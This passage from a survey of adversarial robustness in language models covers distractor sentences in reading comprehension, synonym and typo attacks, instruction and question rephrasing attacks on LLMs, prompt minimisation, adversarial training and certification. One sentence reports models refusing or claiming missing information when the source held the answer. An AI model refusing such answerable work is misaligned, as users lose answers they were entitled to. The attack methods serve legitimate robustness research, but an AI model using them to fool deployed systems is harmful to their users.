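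To write such a sentence, a program alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and changing names and numbers. It then invents an answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The main attack tries all the approved sentences, up to five per question, and uses the one that worsens the model's answer the most. A simpler version adds one of them at random, without querying the model.

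| | Average F1 of 16 models | F1 of human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With the most damaging sentence | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| With a random approved sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |

The random version compares the models with people more fairly. In the main attack, several groups of people answer versions of the same question and only the worst result counts, so ordinary mistakes lower the human score. With a random sentence, people lose 3.4 points and the models lose almost 29.

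Jia and Liang say that their attack exploits overstability, although the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, which is oversensitivity by the definitions above. The terms differ because Jia and Liang are comparing different texts, such as a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. A model that treats these sentences as equivalent is overstable to the change of name and date. If only one of them answers the question, that overstability can make the model switch to the wrong one when both are in the paragraph.

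Mudrakarta and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. For 1,000 attacks on a newer model, they checked whether the added sentence left out any noun or adjective in the question that had strongly influenced the model's answer. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time when such a word was missing and 60% of the time otherwise. So an added sentence is more likely to fool the model if it differs from the question only in words that the model mostly ignores.

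Overstability doesn't explain every failure, though. In another version of the attack, Jia and Liang added ten common English words, chosen to lower the models' scores as much as possible, without deliberately using words from the question. The average F1 score of four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1. The added words hardly resemble an answer, so these failures look more like oversensitivity to irrelevant text.

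### Questions that have lost their answer

Welbl and colleagues looked for altered questions that still made sense but made the original answer clearly wrong. They used SQuAD2.0, a version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions, so a model trained on it can respond that there is no answer. In their example, a paragraph says that the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, a large version of BERT answers "San Mateo" with probability 0.98. When asked instead what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed, it gives the same answer with probability 0.99.

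The attack looks for altered questions x′ that satisfy

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x),

where x is the original question with its paragraph and ŷ is the model's original answer. Requiring the probability to rise rules out cases in which the model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. The program swaps names for other names of the same type, or words for others with the same part of speech. Like input reduction in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, it uses a beam search, here keeping the five best versions at each step.

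Name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of questions when the program could make up to six changes and try 256 random candidates at each step. Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on up to 95%. Welbl and colleagues then checked 100 successful attacks of each kind by hand.

| | Name swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid question with a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Same right answer as before | 5% | 15% |
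| Incoherent question | 5% | 24% |
| Grammatical error | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying each success rate by the share of attacks that were valid gives about 46% for name swaps and 48% for part-of-speech swaps. These estimates are rough, but the two kinds of swap seem to reveal real errors on similar shares of questions, even though their success rates are very different. Both estimates may be too low, because a question can have a valid attack other than the one Welbl and colleagues checked.

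Replacements are easier to find when an attacker is looking for overstability, because they must change the meaning, and most names and words would do that. A substitution attack needs replacements that preserve the meaning, and it risks accidentally changing the right answer. When looking for overstability, the risk is that the program may accidentally produce a paraphrase with the same right answer.

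The attack succeeded more often on questions where the model was less certain. The model's average confidence in its original answer was 72.9% on questions where the attack succeeded and 83.8% on the others. RoBERTa was less vulnerable than BERT, with an attack success rate of 34.5% for name swaps. But BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, which suggests that some questions are likely to produce this error in both models.

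Training a model on unanswerable questions, so that it can decline to answer, appears to help but doesn't solve the problem. With only one name changed and 32 candidates, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions in SQuAD2.0 and 70% in the original SQuAD. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained on the original dataset has no correct way to respond to an unanswerable question. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) found that reading-comprehension models struggled with texts that look alike but differ in meaning, mainly because their training data had too few difficult examples of this kind.

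### How sufficient sets and deletion sets determine each other

Attacks and probes are used to find different errors, but the sets of words they find can describe the same model in two ways. Without "slow", the four-word review becomes "brilliant moving funny", which has a total of 5. Here, a set of words is sufficient if its total is above 0 and dropping any word would bring the total to 0 or below. "Brilliant" is sufficient, with a total of 1, and so are "moving" and "funny" together, with a total of 2. An attacker can change the answer by deleting "brilliant" and either of the other two words, since the remaining word has a total of 0.

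| Kind of set | Sets |
|---|---|
| Sufficient sets | {brilliant}, {moving, funny} |
| Minimal deletion sets | {brilliant, moving}, {brilliant, funny} |

Every deletion set shares at least one word with every sufficient set, because an attacker who left a sufficient set untouched would leave enough words for the model to give its original answer. A set that shares a word with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any word would stop it from being one. The deletion sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

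The deletion sets also determine the sufficient sets, which are the minimal selections that include at least one word from each of {brilliant, moving} and {brilliant, funny}. These are {brilliant}, which covers both deletion sets, and {moving, funny}, which takes one word from each. This two-way relation is known as duality.

Restoring "slow" breaks this relation. "Brilliant" is still sufficient by itself, with a total of 1. But deleting "moving" and "funny" leaves "brilliant slow", which totals 0, so the label becomes "negative" even though the deletion set {moving, funny} shares no word with the sufficient set {brilliant}. The argument above assumed that a sufficient set stays sufficient when other words are present, and "slow" makes that assumption false.

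The relation holds again under a stricter definition, in which a set is sufficient only if the answer stays the same whichever of the other words remain. "Brilliant" alone is no longer sufficient, because "slow" may remain. Any two favourable words are sufficient, because even with "slow" the total is 2 for "brilliant" with "moving" or "funny", and 1 for "moving" with "funny". These three pairs are both the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal deletion sets, and any two of them share a word.

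Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this for classifiers in general. Their definitions cover any permitted change to a word, not only deletion. If f is the model and x the original text, then

- S is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted x′ that keeps all the words in S;
- D is a change set if f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some permitted x′ that alters only words in D.

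S is therefore sufficient exactly when the words outside S do not form a change set. So S must contain at least one word from every change set, which makes it a hitting set. The full theorem is that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa. It applies when any other answer counts as a change, but not when the attacker wants one particular answer.

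The theorem also connects two earlier results for the four-word review. With the synonyms from the substitution attacks, the only minimal change set is {brilliant, moving}, because replacing these words with "splendid" and "touching" lowers the total to 0, and no combination of replacements does so without changing both. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {brilliant} and {moving}, the same two sets that passed the test for guaranteed sufficiency against synonyms. An attack with these synonyms has to change both words to succeed, so keeping either one unchanged is enough to guarantee the prediction against them.

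Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a version that isn't tied to one text. It compares conditions that guarantee an answer for every input with conditions that rule it out. Suppose that reviews can contain only the four words, each at most once. The conditions for the example classifier are:

| Guarantees "positive" | Rules out "positive" |
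|---|---|
| "brilliant" and "moving" present | "brilliant" and "moving" absent |
| "brilliant" and "funny" present | "brilliant" and "funny" absent |
| "moving" and "funny" present | "moving" and "funny" absent, "slow" present |
| "brilliant" present, "slow" absent | |

Every condition on the left contradicts every condition on the right in at least one word. This version also shows the role of "slow" directly, since "brilliant" guarantees the answer only if "slow" is absent. To find an altered text, we choose the condition on the right that requires the fewest changes to the original. Here, all three conditions on the right require two deletions, which give "funny slow", "moving slow" and "brilliant slow".

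Both proofs build on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. In that setting, tests may show that certain groups of parts cannot all be working. A diagnosis must then include at least one part from each group.

### What the duality is good for

The relation gives a practical way to find guaranteed sufficient sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) says that finding the change sets first and then calculating their hitting sets is often quicker than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set. Finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it.

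La Malfa and colleagues used this approach on text, but their search often failed to finish when they allowed large changes to the other words. They solved this by adding a program that generated batches of attacks, each altering only a few words. Each successful attack rules out some of the sets of words that might be enough to protect the answer, and an attack that alters fewer words rules out more of them.

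Ignatiev and colleagues ran experiments on six tabular datasets in 2020. The change sets were smaller than the sufficient sets, with averages of 1.4 to 3.6 features compared with 1.9 to 7.5, but there were usually more of them. The models were collections of small decision trees, so the sizes may be quite different for language models.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the duality also holds when altered inputs must stay within a set distance of the original. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) adds that if a change set exists within that distance, so does an adversarial example. In both papers, an "adversarial example" is any permitted input that changes the prediction, whether or not a person would still give the original answer. The duality therefore relates sets of words, and it can't be used to determine whether a label change caused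 by deleting "brilliant" and "moving" is a mistake.

It also doesn't apply directly to most of the probes. Input reduction and the subset method of Carter and colleagues test a set of words with all the others removed, as in the version of the example that failed when "slow" was put back. The word "did" may be enough to keep an answer when it is the whole question, but an attacker can't infer from this which words to delete from the full question. Working that out would require the stricter kind of sufficient set.

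### Are deletion sets more misleading?

Carter and colleagues argue that searching for a small set of words whose removal changes the decision can produce "adversarial artifacts" that are hard to interpret. They prefer sufficient input subsets, partly because each subset justifies the decision on its own. If they are right, a minimal-input probe should explain a model more meaningfully than a deletion search does.

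The concern is reasonable. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that a search for an explanatory change and a search for an adversarial example can minimise the same expression,

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des).

The first term keeps the altered input x′ close to the original x, the second pushes the model's output towards the desired answer y_des, and λ sets the balance between them. The expression doesn't favour changes that make sense to a person, so the search may well exploit a quirk of the model. But a search for the fewest words that keep an answer doesn't favour meaningful words either.

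Carter and colleagues tested their claim by comparing their subsets with rankings from LIME, integrated gradients and masking one feature at a time, but not with the results of a deletion search. Their best evidence that the subsets are meaningful comes from networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, since biologists already know many of the binding patterns. Across 422 datasets, the subsets matched those patterns better than the rankings did. This supports their method, but it doesn't show that a deletion search would have done worse.

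Neither kind of search consistently gives more sensible results on text. Li and colleagues' deletions from hotel reviews mostly made sense, and so did Carter and colleagues' subsets of beer reviews, but input reduction turned questions about a paragraph into nonsense. The task seems to matter more than the direction of the search.

If artefacts come from texts unlike those in training, sufficient subsets should be more prone to them than small deletion sets. In the beer reviews, testing a sufficient subset usually meant replacing almost all the remaining words with average vectors, whereas a small deletion set leaves most of the text intact.

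The duality is another reason to doubt that either kind of set is inherently more meaningful. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, as a consequence of the theorem, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. Under the strict definition, then, a meaningless word that appears in a deletion set must also appear in a sufficient set. A probe can miss that word only if it uses a weaker definition of "sufficient" or stops before finding all the sets.

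## Do large language models show the same two weaknesses?

A large language model can classify the four-word review without training on labelled reviews. Its prompt might contain an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), a few labelled example reviews, and the review itself. A prompt is called "few-shot" if it includes examples and "zero-shot" if it doesn't. An attack can alter any part of the prompt, and a minimal-input probe can shorten any part.

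Altering the review works as it does with a classifier. Altering the instruction can do more damage, because one instruction often serves for thousands of texts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write this attack as

max over δ in C of Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y).

P is the instruction, δ is the change to it, and C is the set of permitted changes. The model f receives the altered instruction together with a text x, and L measures how far its response is from the right answer y. The sum runs over a dataset, so the attacker looks for a single rewording that makes the total error across all the texts as large as possible.

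The attacker often can't see the model's probabilities, as in a hard-label attack. The attacker can instead use a second language model to grade each response, and keep the input changes that worsen the grade.

### What counts as the same answer?

Unlike a classifier's label, a written response can change in wording without changing in substance, so researchers need a rule for comparing responses. Their rules differ a lot. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, compare only the final answer, which is a number, a letter, or yes or no. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, have models translate requests for computer code into logical formulas, and require the same formulas each time. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, score how similar the two responses are.

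The same response can pass one of these rules and fail another. Adeyemi and colleagues asked six models to answer in a telegraphic style, and compared each response with the one the model gave when free to write at length. In 51.9% of cases, the final answer was right but the response failed a strict test of meaning, in which each text must imply the other. In one example, the model replaced a paragraph of reasoning with "Yes." With other measures of meaning, the share ranged from 41% to 88%. The difference matters to someone who keeps the reasoning as a record rather than using only the final answer.

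### Rewording the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues turned seven existing attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on the instructions for 13 datasets. They measured the damage as

1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original instruction),

so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% counts as a drop of a third. Replacing words did the most damage, with an average drop of 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-Attack. Typos caused drops of 17% and 21%, and irrelevant additions at the end of the instruction 11% and 12%.

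The drop varied far more between models than between attacks. Averaged over all seven attacks, it was 69% for the small open model Vicuna, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure probably understates its weakness. Attacking GPT-4 directly was too expensive, so the researchers reused instructions they had altered to fool ChatGPT, and instructions altered for one model generally had little effect on others.

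Performance fell by 21% on average with few-shot prompts and about 33% with zero-shot prompts, perhaps because the examples in few-shot prompts still show the task when the instruction is unclear. At least 85% of the people who checked the altered instructions found them acceptable. Some of the instructions that the rest rejected may describe a different task, and a model that follows such an instruction hasn't made a mistake.

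The researchers also combined altered instructions with texts from Adversarial GLUE, the human-checked test set by Wang and colleagues. Performance usually fell further, but sometimes it rose. These results all come from models from 2023 or earlier. *PromptBench* (2023), a software library for testing language models, includes the same kinds of attack.

### Rewording the question

More recent tests change the question instead. In many products, a search program finds a relevant document and a language model answers from it, so the answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by altering only the question and leaving the document as it was. A new question q′ counts as equivalent to the original q if each implies the other:

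Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q).

A language model makes this judgment and also decides whether each response agrees with the document. The attack succeeds if the response agreed with the document before the change but not after.

Two of the attacks replace single words with candidates from BERT, much as BERT-Attack does. Against five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gradient-guided attack succeeded on 0% to 27% of questions and the other on 0% to 11%. These rates are far below the 80% or more that TextFooler achieved against BERT classifiers. The comparison is loose, though, because the check on meaning is stricter for these two attacks and both push the model towards one particular response, "Unable to answer".

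Rephrasing the whole question worked much better. In this attack, one language model proposes new phrasings, another rejects those that change the meaning, and a third grades the target's responses to show which phrasings to develop further. The attack needs only the target's written responses, so Sharma and colleagues could run it on commercial models:

| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Documents with false statements |
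|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

Unlike the documents in the other two columns, those in the last column deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from what it learned in training counts as wrong even when its answer is true. Some of the other successes may not be errors either. Two annotators checked a sample of the equivalence judgments, and their agreement with the judging model was substantial but imperfect (0.64 and 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A search through many phrasings may well find those the judging model gets wrong.

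Sharma and colleagues also left the question intact and added up to three tokens at the end. This succeeded on 6% to 82% of questions, depending on the open model and the dataset. The phrase "in not a lot of words" had a similar effect on the visual question answering model from 2018.

### How much of the damage comes from searching?

Rewording lowers accuracy much less when nobody searches for the worst version. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed set of changes, chosen without using the model's responses, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, the table shows the drop in accuracy from the most harmful one, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks.

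| Model | Typos, spacing, split or merged words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were barely more robust than the open ones. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by less than a point, while the searches by Sharma and colleagues succeeded on at least 10% of questions. The tasks and models differ, so the search can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. Paraphrasing can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged even if many of the questions it answers correctly have some other wording that it would get wrong.

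An average can also hide changes that cancel out, when a new wording fixes one answer and spoils another. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in correct answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = (variance between questions) + (average variance within a question).

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each. It gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds, from the wording. In the experiments, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. This is an upper limit, because each model answered each version only once and some responses would have varied even with the same wording.

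There is less evidence on word substitution in stronger models. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT to replace words in legal exam questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well, especially on multiple choice. The hard-label attack by Guo and colleagues also worked against GPT-4o. None of these studies ran a synonym-by-synonym search against the most capable models of late 2026, and Sharma and colleagues left large reasoning models to future work.

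### Why typos do more harm than synonyms

Language models read text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A near-synonym is usually an ordinary word with familiar tokens, but a misspelling such as "meltde" breaks into fragments the model has rarely seen together. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, argue that these fragments lower accuracy. When they mistyped one character in each of 10% of the words in four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Reasoning made the model more vulnerable to the typos.

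On mathematics problems, swapping neighbouring letters lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" made the text longer but left accuracy at 84.0%, so length wasn't the cause of the drop. In another experiment, restoring both the original word vectors and the original attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, recovered 71% of the lost accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further. However, damaged numbers caused most of the failures in mathematics. If a typo turns 16 into 61, the right answer changes too, and the model's new answer may be correct for the altered problem.

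Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tracked character, word and synonym changes through the layers of language models. They studied only small models: four versions of GPT-2 and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They had each model continue a passage and measured how much the continuation changed. At a change rate of 5%, the smallest GPT-2's continuation changed by 13% for synonyms, 21% for random words and 54% for random characters.

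However, replacing 5% of characters damages more words than replacing 5% of words, since it affects about 23% of five-letter words. In the layer-by-layer comparison, character changes and typos left the model's internal activations least like the originals. Some of that difference is misalignment, because these edits also change the number of tokens, so the same position may hold different words in the two texts.

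Their best-controlled result shows that the choice of replacement matters, as well as its position. A gradient-guided attack replaced tokens at random positions, and a control put random tokens in the same positions. For the smallest GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the average loss per token was 11.0 after the attack and 8.5 in the control, compared with 3.9 for the original text. The attack did more damage than the control on all six models.

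### How little of a prompt is enough?

A probe doesn't need probabilities if it only checks whether the answer stays the same. Alfageeh and colleagues used delta debugging, a software-testing method that shortens an input while checking that it still triggers a bug. It divides the input into two parts and tests each one alone. If either part gives the original answer, the method keeps that part and starts again. Otherwise it tries removing one part at a time, and if that fails too, it divides the input more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the answer.

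For the four-word review, the first half, "brilliant moving", totals 3, so the answer is still "positive". The method then splits this half and finds that "brilliant" is enough, after two tests. But if the review were "moving funny brilliant slow", the method would keep "moving funny" and stop, because neither word is enough alone. As with sufficient input subsets, no word can be removed from the result, but a shorter result may exist.

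In the experiment, researchers shortened a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn requests for code into formulas. A shortened version passed if the model still produced its original formulas for two new pairs of requests, both on the first test and when the test was repeated.

| Model | Characters removed, temperature 0 | Characters removed, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
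| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.8% | 78.4% |

On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed. Alfageeh and colleagues estimate that this share rises by 4.3 percentage points for each additional 10 billion parameters. The trend depends on the two largest models, as there is no clear pattern among the other four. They also report that a model's family explains 91% of the variation and its size only 54%. But they gave each of the six models its own "family", so the 91% mostly means that two runs of the same model gave similar results.

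The models needed labels such as "P1" more than notes on how one request related to the next, and 73% of those notes could be removed. A shortened prompt that was enough for one model was often too little for another. At temperature 0, Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens, but other models averaged about 49% accuracy with the same tokens. Gemma's shortened prompt had about 90 tokens, and the other models averaged 96.7% accuracy with it. All these figures come from one example and one task, so the average may be quite different for other prompts.

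Juston and colleagues allowed rewriting as well as removing words. They asked language models to condense 60 prompts averaging 128 words, then compared the responses to the long and short versions. Their most aggressive method reduced the prompts to 4% of their length, or about five words, with Llama 3.1 8B and to 19% with Qwen 2.5 32B. The smaller model compressed more, contrary to the trend above. However, the same model both rewrote and answered the prompts, so the result may reflect how tersely a model writes as much as how few words it needs to answer.

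The responses may not have stayed the same. Their average similarity, on a measure called BERTScore, was between 0.88 and 0.90. That is only slightly above the average of 0.86 that Adeyemi and colleagues found for their telegraphic responses, more than half of which failed the strict test of meaning. The search also gave length and similarity equal weight, so cutting another tenth of the original prompt made up for a loss of 0.10 in similarity.

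### Removing words by part of speech

Adeyemi and colleagues removed words from the question itself in four stages. The first stage drops function words such as "the", "of", "and" and "must". The second keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, the third keeps only nouns and numbers, and the fourth keeps only the first 15 of those nouns and numbers. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They call one model GPT-5.4, but their list of versions gives it as GPT-5 from August 2025.

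| Words kept | GPT-4o, maths | "GPT-5.4", maths | GPT-4o, yes/no | Claude Sonnet 4.6, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.8% | 90.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| All but function words | 74.4% | 82.8% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Nouns, verbs, numbers | 22.1% | 41.5% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Nouns, numbers | 5.8% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| First 15 of those | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Large language models don't keep their answers as words are deleted, unlike the reading-comprehension model, which kept its answer when only "did" was left of the question. Most of the drop in performance comes when adjectives, pronouns and question words are removed, and then verbs. The last row is weak evidence about the effect of missing words, because the response limit also fell from 400 tokens in the first row to 20 in the last, which is too few to work through most mathematics problems.

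Dropping function words didn't save money with most of the commercial models. With GPT-5.4, it shortened the average prompt by 15 tokens but lengthened the average response by 18. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the total cost rose by 15%.

### When should the answer change?

Alfageeh and colleagues shortened an example in the prompt but left the new requests whole, so each request still had a right answer. A model that gives the right answer with only a third of the example handles a redundant prompt well. The same is true of a model that still answers a question correctly when only "the" and "of" are removed.

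A question that has lost a necessary fact is different. In one problem used by Adeyemi and colleagues, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. An automatic compression program cut the problem to about half its length and dropped the words "with four". The shortened version still mentions the muffins, but not how many eggs they use. A good response would ask for that number or state an assumption about it.

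A model that ignores the muffins will answer 26 dollars. One that still answers 18 can't have worked it out from the shortened text, and may have seen this widely used problem in training. Accuracy counts 18 as correct, and both 26 and a request for the missing number as wrong. With this program at its usual setting, three models scored 20% to 35% on the mathematics problems, but that figure doesn't show how many of the responses marked wrong were sensible questions.

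Guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored under 6% when only nouns and numbers were left, so most of their responses can't have contained a usable "yes" or "no". The models may have replied that the question was unclear, which would be the right reaction, or they may have rambled until they reached the length limit. Adeyemi and colleagues didn't record requests for clarification, so their scores don't show which happened.

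A direct test would use pairs of questions, one missing a necessary fact and the other missing an unnecessary one. The model should ask about the missing fact in the first case and answer the question in the second. Testing only the first kind would reward a model that always declines to answer, even though declining is sometimes a mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' successful rephrasing attacks on commercial models, about 23% of the bad responses were refusals, hedges or claims that information was missing, although the document contained the answer.

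## Does fixing one weakness fix the other?

Most defences against word changes train a model to keep its answer when the words change, but the remedy for overstability trains it to lower its confidence when words needed for the answer are removed. Whether one kind of training harms the other depends on which changes the model learns to ignore.

In the four-word review, replacing "brilliant" and "moving" with "splendid" and "touching" lowers the total to 0 and flips the label to "negative". A good repair is to give the two synonyms the same weights as the words they replace, so the swap no longer changes the total. Raising the bias from −2 to 0 also restores the label, because the altered review's total becomes 2, but it makes the model call some negative texts positive. With "never" at −0.5, for example, "never moving slow" used to have a total of −1.5, and the model correctly called it negative.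 Its total is now 0.5, so the model calls it positive.

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels. When Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler's texts, BERT's after-attack accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. One likely reason for the small gain is that a new attack can search for replacements that were not in the added texts.

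Later methods do better, often by producing new altered texts throughout training. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compared several of these methods on older networks. Under attack by PWWS, a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on IMDB reviews was 0.2% after ordinary training and 74.2% after a kind of adversarial training that uses harmful blends of each word's vector with its synonyms' vectors. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.1% to 84.3%.

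*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies the idea to three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers sort them, and reward models rate responses during the training of a language model. Some attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a bad response, and succeed if the passage ranks first or the response outscores a good one. Others insert an unrelated sentence into a good text, and succeed if its score rises.

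For most kinds of edit, training adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s(x) is the score of the original text and s(x′) the score of the edited one. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. The table shows attack success before and after training that combined several methods.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
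| Token swaps chosen by gradient | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Swaps from a masked language model | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

The success rates stayed high partly because the attacker had up to 512 rounds of editing. Training did slow the attacks. Against reward models, the average number of rounds for simple edits rose from 98 to 276, counting each failure as 512. Swaps that fit the context could also make an irrelevant passage relevant after dozens of edits, in which case a high score would be correct.

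Training a model against one kind of attack often did not protect it against another. Training rerankers on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of those swaps from 97.9% to 88.3%, but inserted sentences still worked about a fifth of the time. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made swaps slightly more likely to succeed. With the combined training, average performance in ordinary use rose slightly for retrievers and rerankers and fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9, for reward models.

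### Proving that no combination of synonyms works

A model that survives every attack tried so far may still fall to the next one. Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted change can alter the label. For synonyms, the proof must establish that

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S_adv(x),

where y is the right label and S_adv(x) contains every text that an attacker can make from x with a fixed list of synonyms. Checking the texts one by one is hopeless. A 20-word text with five options for each word has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. At a thousand versions a second, checking them all would take about 3,000 years.

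For the four-word review, a single sum is enough. Suppose the only permitted synonyms are "superb", "stirring", "comical" and "sluggish", which allow 16 versions. The model only adds, so the worst version has the lowest weight in every position:

2.5 + 1 + 1.8 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.8.

This is above 0, so none of the 16 versions can flip the label. If the list also includes "splendid" and "touching", the lowest total is −0.7 and there is no proof.

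Interval bound propagation extends this calculation to neural networks. It finds the lowest and highest values that each number in the first layer can take, uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues to the output. The text is safe if the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score.

The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the method treats the numbers as independent even when they come from the same word. For example, subtracting a number between 1 and 3 from itself always gives 0, but the method would give a range from −2 to 2. Training a network to keep its ranges narrow also lowers its accuracy. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics.

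Their own method, S-GBT, limits how steeply the output can change and how quickly that steepness can itself change. If δ is the change to the input numbers, then each output F satisfies

F(x′) ≥ F(x) − Σ_j M_j|δ_j| − ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|.

M_j is a limit on the slope for input j, and T_jk is a limit on the curvature for inputs j and k. The curvature term matters when an attacker changes several words, because two changes together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Training adds all the M and T values to the loss as penalties, so the network learns to keep them small.

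Bouri and colleagues describe their results as certified accuracy, but the figures come from running three attacks on 1,000 texts that each model had classified correctly. They therefore measure how well each model resists those attacks, and another attack might succeed more often. For the LSTM, the bounds also cover only the last step of the network in each direction, which is only part of the computation from the words to the label.

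Under PWWS on IMDB, the LSTM kept 86.1% of its correct answers with S-GBT and a CNN kept 80.3%. With an earlier method that limits only the slope, they kept 76.8% and 76.3%. But S-GBT lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 79.4%. Multiplying accuracy on unaltered reviews by the share of correct answers kept gives the share of all reviews that a model gets right both before and after the attack. For the CNN, this is about 64% with S-GBT and 69% with the slope limit alone, while for the LSTM it is 76% and 69%. The gain from controlling curvature therefore depends on the network.

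### Voting over random copies

Random smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, without calculating ranges inside the network. Changing one more word can change the mix of copies only by a limited amount, so a label that wins by a wide enough margin must still win.

Suppose each copy of the four-word review loses each word with a probability of one half. The classifier labels 9 of the 16 equally likely copies positive, a narrow majority. If an attacker first deletes "moving", only 3 of the 8 possible copies are positive and the vote flips, so a guarantee requires a much wider margin.

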